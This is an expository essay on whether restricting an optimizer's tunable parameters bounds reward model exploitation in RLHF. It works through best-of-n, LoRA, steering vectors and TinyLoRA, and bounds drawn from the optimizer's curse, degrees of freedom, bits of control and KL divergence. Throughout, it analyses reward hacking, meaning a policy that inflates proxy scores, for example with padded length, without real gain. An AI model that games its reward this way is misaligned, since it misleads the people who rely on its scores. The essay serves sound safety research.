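# Does Limiting the Number of Tunable Parameters Reduce Reward Model Exploitation?

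## Reward models, overoptimization and the controls an optimizer can tune

A reward model is a machine-learned function that scores an AI system's outputs, standing in for human judgement where people cannot grade every output themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score is only an estimate of quality, an optimizer can, with enough optimization, find answers that score highly but have little merit. One possible remedy is to let the optimizer adjust only a handful of numbers instead of billions of weights. Whether this works depends on what those numbers control and what counts as success.

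### Training a scorer on comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one, so the training data consist of comparisons. OpenAI collected them for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by having contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each recording that a person preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x.

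Engineers usually build the reward model out of a language model. They remove its last layer and attach one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). To connect that number with the comparisons they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), averaged over all pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the preferred answer leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1, in which case the next adjustment moves the two scores towards the human order. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, adding a constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, in the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so a score of 7 is meaningful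 only relative to other scores.

Reward models are imperfect partly because their training labels are noisy. The contractors Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the people who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of people outside that group 69.6% of the time. The models' accuracy was close to the rate at which the contractors agreed, so much of this error is probably irreducible.

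Systematic errors do more harm because an optimizer can exploit them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give length as the standard example in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Human raters tend to score longer answers higher, perhaps because length looks like thoroughness. A reward model trained on their choices learns this correlation and rewards length even when the extra words are padding. Strong optimization also produces kinds of answers that were rare in the comparison data, for which the reward model's scores have little basis in human judgment.

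### Pushing on the score

For a given prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, which the field calls a policy and writes π(y|x). Reinforcement learning samples answers from the policy, scores them, raises the probability of the better-scoring ones and repeats. Left alone, this can carry the policy far from its starting point π₀ and into the reward model's weak spots. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance:

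maximize E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The coefficient τ sets how much reward the new policy π must gain for each unit of KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers drawn from the new policy, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the starting policy gives two answers equally often and the new one gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the divergence is large when the new policy often gives answers that the old one almost never gave. A KL budget, B, is a cap on the divergence.

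The proxy reward is the score that the optimizer raises, and the gold reward is the quality that people actually want. Human judgement at every step of an experiment is too expensive, so researchers often use a stronger scoring model to supply the gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained smaller proxies on its labels, and plotted both scores as optimization went on. They first shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero on each, then rescaled them, because the gap between two scores is hard to interpret unless their scales match.

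Suppose an assistant has only one adjustable setting, t, the amount of extra detail in its answers. The average proxy reward rises by t, while the gold reward changes by t − t²/4, because the first additions inform the reader and later ones waste the reader's time.

| Setting t | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
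| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The last column shows exploitation, the part of the gain in proxy reward that isn't matched by a gain in gold reward. Exploitation is present from the first step, while the assistant is still improving. Overoptimization begins only after t = 2, when the proxy reward keeps rising but the gold reward starts to fall.

Lambert notes that overoptimization differs from overfitting. An overfit model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Under overoptimization, the policy can score as well on new prompts as on its training prompts, but the score measures the wrong thing.

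### The controls, from one number to billions

The smallest common control is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The system draws n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The operator sets only n, and a larger n selects more strongly for proxy reward.

Its divergence from the starting policy has a simple formula. Give every answer its rank u, between 0 and 1, in the starting policy's own distribution of scores. A single draw has a uniformly distributed rank, and the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The logarithm of the ratio is log n + (n−1) log u, and under the new density log u averages −1/n, so

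KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Many papers used it as an exact equality, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound, and a loose one in some cases. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. Long texts often meet this condition because any particular wording is improbable.

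The remaining controls change the model's computation. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the easiest to start from. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, and LoRA freezes each matrix W and trains an addition to it:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B is d_out × r and A is r × d_in, where the rank r is small. (Implementations also multiply BA by a fixed scale.) Training the full matrix adjusts d_in · d_out numbers, whereas LoRA adjusts r(d_in + d_out) (*Bayesian-LoRA*, 2026). For a square matrix of width 4,096 at rank 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or 256 times fewer. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, used this rank and width on a 7-billion-parameter model and trained 16.7 million parameters in all, about 0.2%. The reduction is greater for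 larger models. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

A steering vector is simpler than LoRA because it adds the same constant to a layer's output whatever the input x, while LoRA adds B(Ax), which varies with x. Earlier researchers computed steering vectors by comparing the model's internal activations on contrasting prompts, but an optimizer can also train them. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) put one at the end of every layer and trained only these vectors with reinforcement learning. The number of trained parameters is the number of layers times the width of the model's internal state.

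LoRA cannot shrink very far, since even at rank 1 its size depends on the width of the model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got around this with an adapter they call TinyLoRA. They decompose each weight matrix into its leading directions, U, Σ and V, and keep these fixed. They then draw fixed random matrices P₁, …, P_u and train only the coefficients v₁, …, v_u in

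W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

Each coefficient scales one preset recombination of the matrix's main directions. Several matrices can share the same coefficients, which brings the total below one per matrix. Tuning just 13 coefficients raised a model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 76% to 91%.

All these controls fit the same network, Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model that researchers use heavily for such work:

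| Control | What the optimizer sets | Free parameters | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | the number of draws | 1 | the definition |
| TinyLoRA | shared coefficients | 13 | Morris and colleagues |
| Steering vectors | one constant vector in each of 28 layers | 100,352 | 28 × 3,584 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | thin additions to the weight matrices | about 2.5 million | *How Low Can You Go* (2026) |
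| LoRA, rank 32 | thicker additions | about 81 million | *How Low Can You Go* |
| Full fine-tuning | every weight | 7,615,487,488 | Morris and colleagues |

The first row should be read with caution because the number of tunable parameters doesn't capture how differently best-of-n and a steering vector use the reward model. Best-of-n has one adjustable number, but it uses the reward model to choose among n candidates for every prompt, whereas a steering vector is fixed after training and applied to all prompts.

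### Number, distance and direction

A limit on an optimizer can restrict how many parameters may change (k, out of d in the full space), how far the policy may move, or the directions in which it may move. These limits are separate, but discussions of small adapters often treat them as one because a small adapter tends to impose all three.

The number of tunable parameters does not determine how far a policy moves from its starting point. Multiplying a trained steering vector by 100 leaves the parameter count unchanged, but the outputs may become text that the starting policy would almost never produce. Full fine-tuning under a heavy KL penalty can adjust seven billion weights and end with a KL divergence of only 0.1 nats from the starting policy.

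Gao and colleagues observe that some changes to a policy increase KL without raising either the proxy or the gold reward, while very small but well-aimed changes can alter behaviour substantially with little increase in KL. They therefore warn against using KL to compare how much two different methods have optimized.

*Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) held the number of tunable parameters fixed at 100,352 and varied what those parameters were. The reward was agreement with the model's own majority answer. On LogicVista, a benchmark of reasoning about images, steering vectors raised accuracy from 37.5% to 43.4%, while a LoRA adapter of the same size lowered it to 35.9%. The paper explains this difference using g, the direction in the full weight space along which the reward increases fastest. The improvement that a small step can guarantee depends on the squared length of g's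 projection onto the directions that the tunable parameters allow. The number of those directions does not appear in the formula. Across nine sets of steering parameters of equal size, one per layer tested, this squared length varied by orders of magnitude, and its rank correlation with how well training went was 0.92.

That is good evidence that parameter count alone does not determine what a control can do, but it is not evidence about safety. The gradient g comes from the proxy reward used in training, so a control that captures much of g may be capturing real improvement or exploitable error.

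### What a bound would have to cap

"Fewer parameters bound reward hacking" could mean at least three things.

It could mean that an optimizer with k tunable parameters can raise the proxy score by at most some amount that depends on k. This kind of statement is the easiest to prove, but by itself it guarantees little about the gold reward. In the table of invented figures, holding t to 4 caps the proxy gain at 4, but the assistant is no better at that setting than at the start. With a worse reward model, the gold reward could fall by 100 while the proxy gain stayed within its cap.

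Reducing exploitation could mean capping it. Gold gain equals proxy gain minus exploitation, so if exploitation is capped at 1, a proxy gain of 3 guarantees a gold gain of at least 2. Users of the reward model would most like to have such a cap, because they would then know how far to trust the score.

Or it could mean that overoptimization does not occur, in that gold reward never falls as optimization continues. This neither implies a cap on exploitation nor follows from one. Proxy reward might rise by 10 while gold reward rises by only 0.1, which is a large amount of exploitation with no decline in gold reward. And a policy can stay under an exploitation cap of 1 while its gold reward falls slightly from its peak. A weaker version requires only that gold reward end no lower than it started. The example satisfies this version up to t = 4, but the stronger one only up to t = 2.

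### Why fewer parameters might help, and why they might not

The argument for limiting tunable parameters is that a reward model's errors are scattered across an enormous space of possible policies, and an optimizer with k parameters can reach only a small part of it. An exploit that needs many coordinated changes, such as a strange string of words that scores well on a particular kind of prompt, will usually lie outside that part. Sun and colleagues offered a similar hypothesis. They removed the KL penalty while training with LoRA, saw no drop in how often a panel of AI judges preferred the model's answers, and suggested that LoRA itself acts as a regularizer because it leaves most of the network unchanged. They lacked the hardware to test full fine-tuning without the penalty, so they could not determine whether LoRA had made the penalty unnecessary or it was unnecessary anyway.

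However, one effective exploit is enough for overoptimization, as happened with the invented assistant, which had only one parameter. Answer length is a single feature, and plausibly a single steering direction. Wang and colleagues cite work by Singhal and colleagues that attributes a large share of the reward gains in standard RLHF to longer answers. Restricting the optimizer may even favour such shortcuts, because a few parameters can easily make every answer longer but may not be able to improve the reasoning about each particular question.

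## Statistical theory: how the number of choices inflates the winning score

Statisticians have long studied a simpler problem that resembles reward model exploitation. Someone scores several options, each with some error, and picks the one with the highest score. On average, that score is higher than the option's true value, and the excess grows with the number of options. An optimizer with fewer tunable parameters has fewer policies to choose from, so this result is the best theoretical support for limiting them. However, the result supports a limit only if the number of parameters is a fair measure of the number of choices, which it often isn't.

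### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the decision maker is disappointed by an average of 0.85. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options, 1.54 with ten and about 2 with thirty.

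*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves in two steps that disappointment, the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, is never negative on average. Suppose A is the chosen option and B is the truly best one. Replacing A's true value with B's cannot increase the difference, because B is worth at least as much. Replacing A's estimate with B's cannot increase it either, because A had the highest estimate. The result is the error in B's estimate, which averages zero, so the average disappointment is at least zero. The errors need not be normal or independent.

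For a reward model, the options are the policies the optimizer can reach, the estimates are their proxy rewards, and the true values are their gold rewards. If the reward model scores the starting policy correctly on average, the expected disappointment equals the expected exploitation.

The curse also shrinks as the gaps between the options' true values grow, because noise is then less likely to decide the winner. Smith and Winkler tested three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, keeping the standard deviation of the errors at 1. At Δ = 1 the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. At Δ = 3 the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper gave the disappointment at Δ = 1 as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) traced to a mistake in their simulation and corrected.

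Shared errors also weaken the curse, because an error that raises every estimate equally cannot affect the choice. For example, two equally good options might each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the decision maker will pick an overrated option. If the errors are always identical, the winning estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average.

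Choosing the highest estimate is more dangerous when some estimates are less accurate than others. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine boxes each hold 45 coins, but their labels can be wrong by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest reads 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50. Reward models plausibly have this problem too, with larger scoring errors on unfamiliar kinds of answers.

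Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the decision maker combines each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are before choosing. This pulls extreme estimates back towards the average and, if the prior is right, removes the curse. Ben-Haim objects that the decision maker may have no good source for these probability distributions. Even with a correct prior, if it is the same for every option and the estimates are equally noisy, the correction shrinks all the estimates in proportion, so the decision maker has a more realistic expectation but makes the same choice.

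### Degrees of freedom and optimism

A statistician who fits a curve to data is also choosing among options, but there are infinitely many of them, so counting them is no use. The standard replacement is a quantity called effective degrees of freedom. Suppose each observation yᵢ is a true mean μᵢ plus independent noise with variance σ², and a fitting procedure turns the observations into fitted values ŷᵢ. Then

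df = (1/σ²) · Σ cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ).

Each covariance measures how much a fitted value moves with the noise in its own observation. A procedure whose fitted values don't depend on the data has zero degrees of freedom, and one that reproduces all n observations exactly has n.

The definition comes from work on why models look better on their own training data than on new data. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, gave the reason: the statistician uses the data twice, to fit the model and then to check it. The resulting gap, which Efron called optimism, has an exact formula for squared error:

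expected error on new observations − expected error on the original ones = 2σ² · df.

On a new observation, the expected squared error is σ² plus the expected squared distance between the fitted value and the true mean. On the original observation, it is the same sum minus 2cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ), because the fit has moved towards that observation's noise. Subtracting the second error from the first and adding up over all the observations gives the formula.

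In linear regression with p predictors, df is exactly p. The fitted values are ŷ = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ and X is the matrix of predictors, so cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) = σ²Hᵢᵢ. The degrees of freedom are therefore the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries. Reordering the factors of a matrix product cyclically does not change its trace, so this equals the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX, the p × p identity matrix, which is p. Every coefficient adds 2σ² of optimism, whatever its predictor measures. The intuition behind the proposal is correct in this case, because halving the number of parameters halves the optimism.

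The amount of data matters as much as the number of parameters. Efron fitted a two-parameter model that used distance to predict whether a professional football player's field-goal kicks would succeed. The model was wrong on 31% of the 100 kicks it was fitted to, and Efron estimated that this understated the true error rate by only 1.2 percentage points. When the same model was fitted to a random 20 of those kicks, the estimate rose to 6.6 points.

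Limiting how far parameters move also reduces degrees of freedom. Ridge regression keeps all p coefficients but penalizes their squared size with a weight γ. Its degrees of freedom are

df = Σ eⱼ/(eⱼ + γ),

where the eⱼ are the eigenvalues of XᵀX, as *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) sets out. If all the eigenvalues are 1 and γ is 9, each coefficient counts for a tenth of a degree of freedom, so a model with 100 coefficients is as prone to optimism as an ordinary regression with 10. A penalty on distance has done the work of a cut in the number of parameters. KL-based bounds, the subject of the next section, extend this idea to policies.

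### What a search costs

The number of parameters no longer matches the degrees of freedom when the procedure uses the data to choose which parameters to include. Suppose a statistician has 100 useless candidate predictors and keeps only the one that fits best, so the final model has a single coefficient.

Let the predictors x₁, …, x₁₀₀ be orthogonal and of length 1, and let y be pure noise. The quantities zⱼ = xⱼ·y/σ are then independent standard normal variables. Fitting predictor j alone reduces the squared error by σ²zⱼ², so the winner is the predictor with the largest zⱼ². Because the true means are all zero, the sum of the covariances is the expected value of Σŷᵢyᵢ, which is σ² times the winner's zⱼ². Hence

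df = E[max(z₁², …, z₁₀₀²)] ≈ 7.7.

If the statistician had named the predictor in advance, the fit would have used E[z²] = 1 degree of freedom. The other 6.7 come from searching for the best candidate. The total is 3.8 with 10 candidates and 11.9 with 1,000, so it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, credits the general result to Ye, who showed in 1998 that keeping the best k of the useless predictors uses degrees of freedom equal to the expected sum of the k largest z² values.

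Tibshirani introduced the term "search degrees of freedom" for the degrees of freedom that come from choosing which predictors to keep, and calculated them for a rule that keeps every predictor whose estimated effect passes a threshold. With 100 useless candidates, search degrees of freedom peak at nearly 50, when the rule keeps about 32 predictors on average. Estimating the coefficients adds about 32 more.

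Another of Tibshirani's examples counts against the view that smaller models are safer. Ten of the 100 predictors now have strong real effects. When the rule keeps ten, it selects the same ten every time, so the search adds almost no degrees of freedom and the total is about 10. When the rule keeps only five on average, many different sets of five are about equally good, and noise determines which one is selected. The search then adds more than 30 degrees of freedom, bringing the total above 35, so halving the model's size more than triples its optimism. An optimizer with too few parameters to make all the worthwhile changes to a policy could be in a similar position, choosing between partial improvements based on noise in the reward model.

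Searching among predictors need not raise a model's total degrees of freedom if something else restricts the fit. The lasso, a regression method, selects predictors and shrinks their coefficients towards zero. The shrinkage exactly offsets the degrees of freedom added by the search, so the total equals the average number of predictors the lasso keeps.

No formula exists for how many degrees of freedom a complicated procedure uses, but Ye's generalized degrees of freedom measure this directly. The statistician adds a little random noise to the observations, reruns the entire procedure, and records how much each fitted value changes in response to the noise. *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles* (Elder, 2003) applied this method to decision trees, which predict by splitting the data repeatedly at thresholds. Each split used about 3.67 degrees of freedom, or 4.96 when the inputs included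 eight additional irrelevant ones. Averaging five trees reduced these figures to 3.05 and 4.15, although the averaged model has many more parameters than a single tree.

Elder gives the example of a 2001 data-mining competition in which the winning model used only three variables, but the data set contained 140,000 candidate variables and only 2,000 cases. Nobody could judge the risk of overfitting from those three variables alone. Nor can anyone judge it from the size of a 13-parameter adapter if its designers tried many layers, directions and settings against the reward model and reported the best.

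Degrees of freedom can be a poor measure of how flexible a procedure is. *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Janson, Fithian and Hastie, 2013) gives an example with two observations, each with a true mean of 10,000 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The procedure could fit only one observation and had to predict zero for the other, so it kept whichever was larger. Noise alone determined which that was, so the fitted values jumped between roughly (10,000, 0) and (0, 10,000). In simulation, this one-coefficient model had about 5,630 degrees of freedom, compared with 2 for fitting both observations. The resulting optimism, about 11,300 units of squared error, is tiny beside the 100 million or so that comes from predicting zero for an observation near 10,000. The degrees of freedom are high mainly because the choice between observations is unstable, not because the model is flexible.

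Janson and colleagues also studied procedures that pick the closest fit from a fixed set of allowed fits. They proved that if the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members, the degrees of freedom cannot exceed its dimension. If the set is not convex, there is always some true mean for which the degrees of freedom grow without limit as the noise shrinks. A network's outputs depend nonlinearly on its weights, so the policies that a small adapter can reach presumably form a curved, non-convex set. The number of parameters, which limits the degrees of freedom in linear regression, is therefore not guaranteed to limit them for adapters.

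### One parameter with infinite capacity

Learning theorists also measure capacity with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a family of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three, because lines can separate three points that are not all in a row in all eight possible ways, but cannot separate any four points in all sixteen. Like degrees of freedom, the VC dimension often equals the number of parameters in simple cases.

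*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard counterexample to the idea that having few parameters limits a model's capacity. The family of rules sign(sin(ωx)) has one parameter, the frequency ω, but infinite VC dimension. A proof in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) for a closely related square wave shows how a single parameter can achieve this by storing the labels in its binary digits.

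Suppose the points are 2, 4, 8 and 16 and the desired labels are 1, 0, 1 and 1. Writing the labels after a binary point and adding a final 1 to avoid ties gives 0.10111, or 0.71875 in decimal. Multiplying this number by the four points gives 1.4375, 2.875, 5.75 and 11.5. The whole-number parts are 1, 2, 5 and 11, which are odd where the label is 1 and even where it is 0. With ω = 0.71875π, sin(ωx) is negative at the points with odd whole-number parts and positive at the other point, so its sign recovers all four labels. The same method works for a longer list of labels, using more digits.

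If a single parameter can encode any list of labels, it can also encode which policy has the largest scoring error, so no theorem can bound exploitation by the number of parameters alone. Nobody would build a control like this on purpose, and turning up a steering vector changes a model's answers far more smoothly.

The example also suggests counting bits of precision instead of parameters, because each extra label uses up another binary digit. A 16-bit parameter has at most 65,536 settings, so it cannot produce all 131,072 possible labelings of 17 points. Conversely, *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024) constructs neural networks in which one parameter, with a number of bits proportional to b, can give b inputs any labels.

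### Bits of control

If a control has b bits, the optimizer can choose among at most N = 2ᵇ policies, which is enough to bound the optimizer's curse. Let eᵢ be the reward model's error on policy i, its proxy reward minus its gold reward. Assume each error has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, meaning E[exp(t·eᵢ)] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. Roughly, large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

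Whatever policy the optimizer ends up with, its error is at most the largest of the N errors. For any t > 0,

exp(t·E[max eᵢ]) ≤ E[exp(t·max eᵢ)] ≤ Σ E[exp(t·eᵢ)] ≤ N·exp(t²σ²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality, by which the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. The second holds because the largest term is one of the terms in the sum, and the third is the sub-Gaussian assumption. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

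E[max eᵢ] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N). Since ln N = b ln 2,

expected selection bias ≤ σ√(2b ln 2).

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same steps to derive an upper bound on how much a policy can gain by choosing among the answers in its preference data. The bound holds for any optimization algorithm and does not require the errors to be independent.

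The table applies the bound to four controls on Qwen2.5-7B, assuming 16 bits per parameter.

| Tunable parameters | Bits of control | Bound on selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4.7σ |
| 13 | 208 | 17σ |
| 100,352 (steering vectors) | 1.6 million | 1,500σ |
| 7.6 billion (every weight) | 122 billion | 410,000σ |

The bound is fairly tight for small controls. The largest of 65,536 independent normal errors averages about 4.3σ, and the bound is 4.7σ. For full fine-tuning, the bound is 410,000σ, which is useless because it is far outside the range of scores that any reward model produces. The bound is so large because it counts every setting that full fine-tuning allows as a separate chance to find a large error, even though most of these settings are either nearly identical to one another or so far away that training never reaches them.

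This is a real argument for small controls, and the 13-parameter adapter from the previous section shows that such a control can still be useful. The bound can also account for the search behind an adapter. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each adapter size and kept the best, which adds log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, to the 208 and raises the bound by less than 1%. Choosing which 13 of the 7.6 billion weights to train would add far more. There are about 2³⁹⁴ ways to choose them, so the choice would add about 394 bits, more than the weights' values use, and raise the bound from 17σ to 29σ. TinyLoRA avoids this increase because it draws its directions at random before training starts.

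Using more bits per parameter also raises the bound, which is 24σ for thirteen 32-bit parameters. Morris and colleagues found that, for a given number of bytes, 32-bit parameters worked better than 16-bit ones.

The sub-Gaussian assumption matters more than any of these adjustments. If the errors have standard deviation σ but can have heavier tails than a normal distribution, the bound becomes σ√N. For one 16-bit parameter, that is 256σ instead of 4.7σ, and for 13 parameters it is about 10³¹σ. Whether limiting the number of parameters offers any protection therefore depends on the reward model's most extreme errors, where there is least evidence.

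### What σ means for a whole policy

A bound of 17σ sounds large, but σ is the scale of the error in a policy's average score over many prompts, which can be much smaller than the error in the score of one answer. Let s be the scale for a single answer. If the errors on m prompts are independent, σ = s/√m, and the bound becomes

s√(2(b/m) ln 2).

The bound then depends on the number of bits per prompt. Morris and colleagues' data set of 7,500 arithmetic problems can illustrate the scale, although they checked answers exactly and had no reward model to exploit. With that many prompts, training 13 parameters gives 0.03 bits per prompt and a bound of 0.2s, while training every weight gives 16 million bits per prompt and a bound of about 4,700s.

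Measured in bits, best-of-n is a much larger control than the adapter because it makes a new choice for every prompt. Best-of-1,000 uses about 10 bits per prompt, or about 75,000 bits over 7,500 prompts, compared with 208 for the adapter. The bound for best-of-1,000 stays at 3.7s regardless of the number of prompts, because each new prompt adds a new choice as well as a new error.

For a trained adapter, errors that are independent across prompts are a relatively mild problem. They are a form of overfitting, which the operator can detect by scoring the policy on held-out prompts. The adapter has had no chance to select for the errors on those prompts, so the inflation disappears.

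Errors that prompts have in common are harder to deal with. A reward model might happen to overrate a confident tone on all subjects, for instance. If any two prompts' errors have correlation ρ, then

σ = s√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

σ never falls below s√ρ, however many prompts the operator adds. With 7,500 prompts, a correlation of just 0.01 makes σ 0.1s and raises the bound for 13 parameters from 0.2s to 1.7s. Testing on new prompts will not reveal this part of the inflation, which is overoptimization in Lambert's sense, not overfitting.

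### Biases that survive retraining

The bound assumes that the error on each policy averages zero. A trained reward model's errors are fixed, so the natural reading is that the average is over many reward models, each trained on new comparisons from the same population of raters. Some errors would change from one reward model to the next, such as a bias toward a phrase that a few raters happened to favour. These are random in the sense the bound requires, even if a given reward model makes them on every prompt. Other errors would recur in every reward model, because they reflect what the raters reward or how the model learns. The preference for long answers is probably one of them.

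Write the error on policy i as βᵢ + ξᵢ, where βᵢ is the part that comes back and ξᵢ is the part that varies around zero. For an optimizer that starts at policy 0, with b bits of control,

expected exploitation ≤ (largest βᵢ − β₀) + σ√(2b ln 2),

where σ now measures only the varying part. A bias that is the same for all policies cancels in the first term. A bias in favour of some feature does not cancel, because the optimizer can produce more of that feature.

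Suppose a reward model adds half a point for every extra 100 words, whatever the prompt, and the extra words are padding. Suppose also that the optimizer controls a single bit, which either leaves answers alone or makes them 1,000 words longer, and that σ is 0.1. The bound on selection bias is then 0.1 × √(2 ln 2), or about 0.12 points. Switching to the longer answers raises the proxy reward by 5 points and leaves the gold reward unchanged. Nearly all of the exploitation therefore comes from the first term, even though one bit is the smallest control an optimizer can have.

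Using fewer parameters can still reduce the first term if those parameters happen not to affect the biased feature. That depends on which policies the control can produce. One parameter that sets the length would be fully exposed to this length bias, which thirteen parameters that cannot affect length would avoid.

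## Information theory: bounds from distance and from preference data

The bits-of-control bound counts every policy an optimizer could choose, even strange ones and near-duplicates. Information theorists instead measure how far the optimizer actually moves the policy, as a KL divergence from the starting policy. This distance gives a cap on exploitation that does not depend on the number of tunable parameters, so it applies equally to a steering vector and to full fine-tuning. The cap covers systematic biases as well as random errors, but it assumes that the reward model almost never makes enormous errors.

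### What a nat of divergence can buy

Let Q be the distribution of the starting policy's answers to a prompt, and P the distribution after optimization. For any function f that assigns a number to each answer, the entropy inequality says

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^f].

To prove it, multiply Q's probability of each answer by e^f and divide by E_Q[e^f] so that the total is 1. Call the result Q_f. Writing out the divergence of P from Q_f gives

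KL(P‖Q_f) = KL(P‖Q) − E_P[f] + ln E_Q[e^f],

and the inequality follows because a KL divergence is never negative.

Now let r be a score with average μ under the starting policy, and set f = t(r − μ) for some t > 0. Assume that r is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, so that E_Q[e^f] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2). Here σ describes how much scores vary among the starting policy's answers. If the KL budget is B, the inequality becomes

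t · (E_P[r] − μ) ≤ B + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t bounds the gain by B/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2B)/σ, where the two terms are equal, and so

gain ≤ σ√(2B).

The gain in reward is therefore at most one standard deviation at half a nat, two at 2 nats and four at 8 nats. If B is an average over many prompts, the same bound holds for the average gain, because the square root is concave.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives this bound for language models and points out that no algorithm can break it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows that the best possible policy attains the bound exactly when scores are normally distributed, so no proof can tighten it in general. Best-of-1,000 comes close. It uses 5.9 nats, for which the bound is 3.4σ, and the best of 1,000 normal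 scores averages 3.2σ above the mean.

Nothing in the derivation requires r to be a reward. Substituting the scoring error, proxy reward minus gold reward, gives

exploitation ≤ σₑ√(2B),

where σₑ is the scale of the error among the starting policy's answers. If σₑ is 0.5 and B is 2, exploitation is at most 1 point. The operator can estimate σₑ by asking people to grade a sample of the starting policy's answers, although a sample says little about very rare errors.

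This cap would have limited exploitation of the previous section's length bias, which added half a point per 100 words of padding and let an optimizer with one bit of control gain 5 points. If the lengths of the starting policy's answers are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 words, then σₑ is 0.5, and gaining 5 points from the bias requires at least 50 nats. A budget of 2 nats would have limited the gain to 1 point.

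### Information about the errors

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, reached the same formula while studying analysts who look at their data before deciding which result to report. Let φᵢ be the estimates the analyst could report, each sub-Gaussian around its true value μᵢ with scale σ, and let T be the one the analyst picks. Then

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2I(T; φ)).

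The mutual information I(T; φ) measures how much the choice depends on the estimates. It is the average KL divergence between the distribution of the choice given the estimates and its overall distribution. The proof above applies here, with the overall distribution in place of the starting policy.

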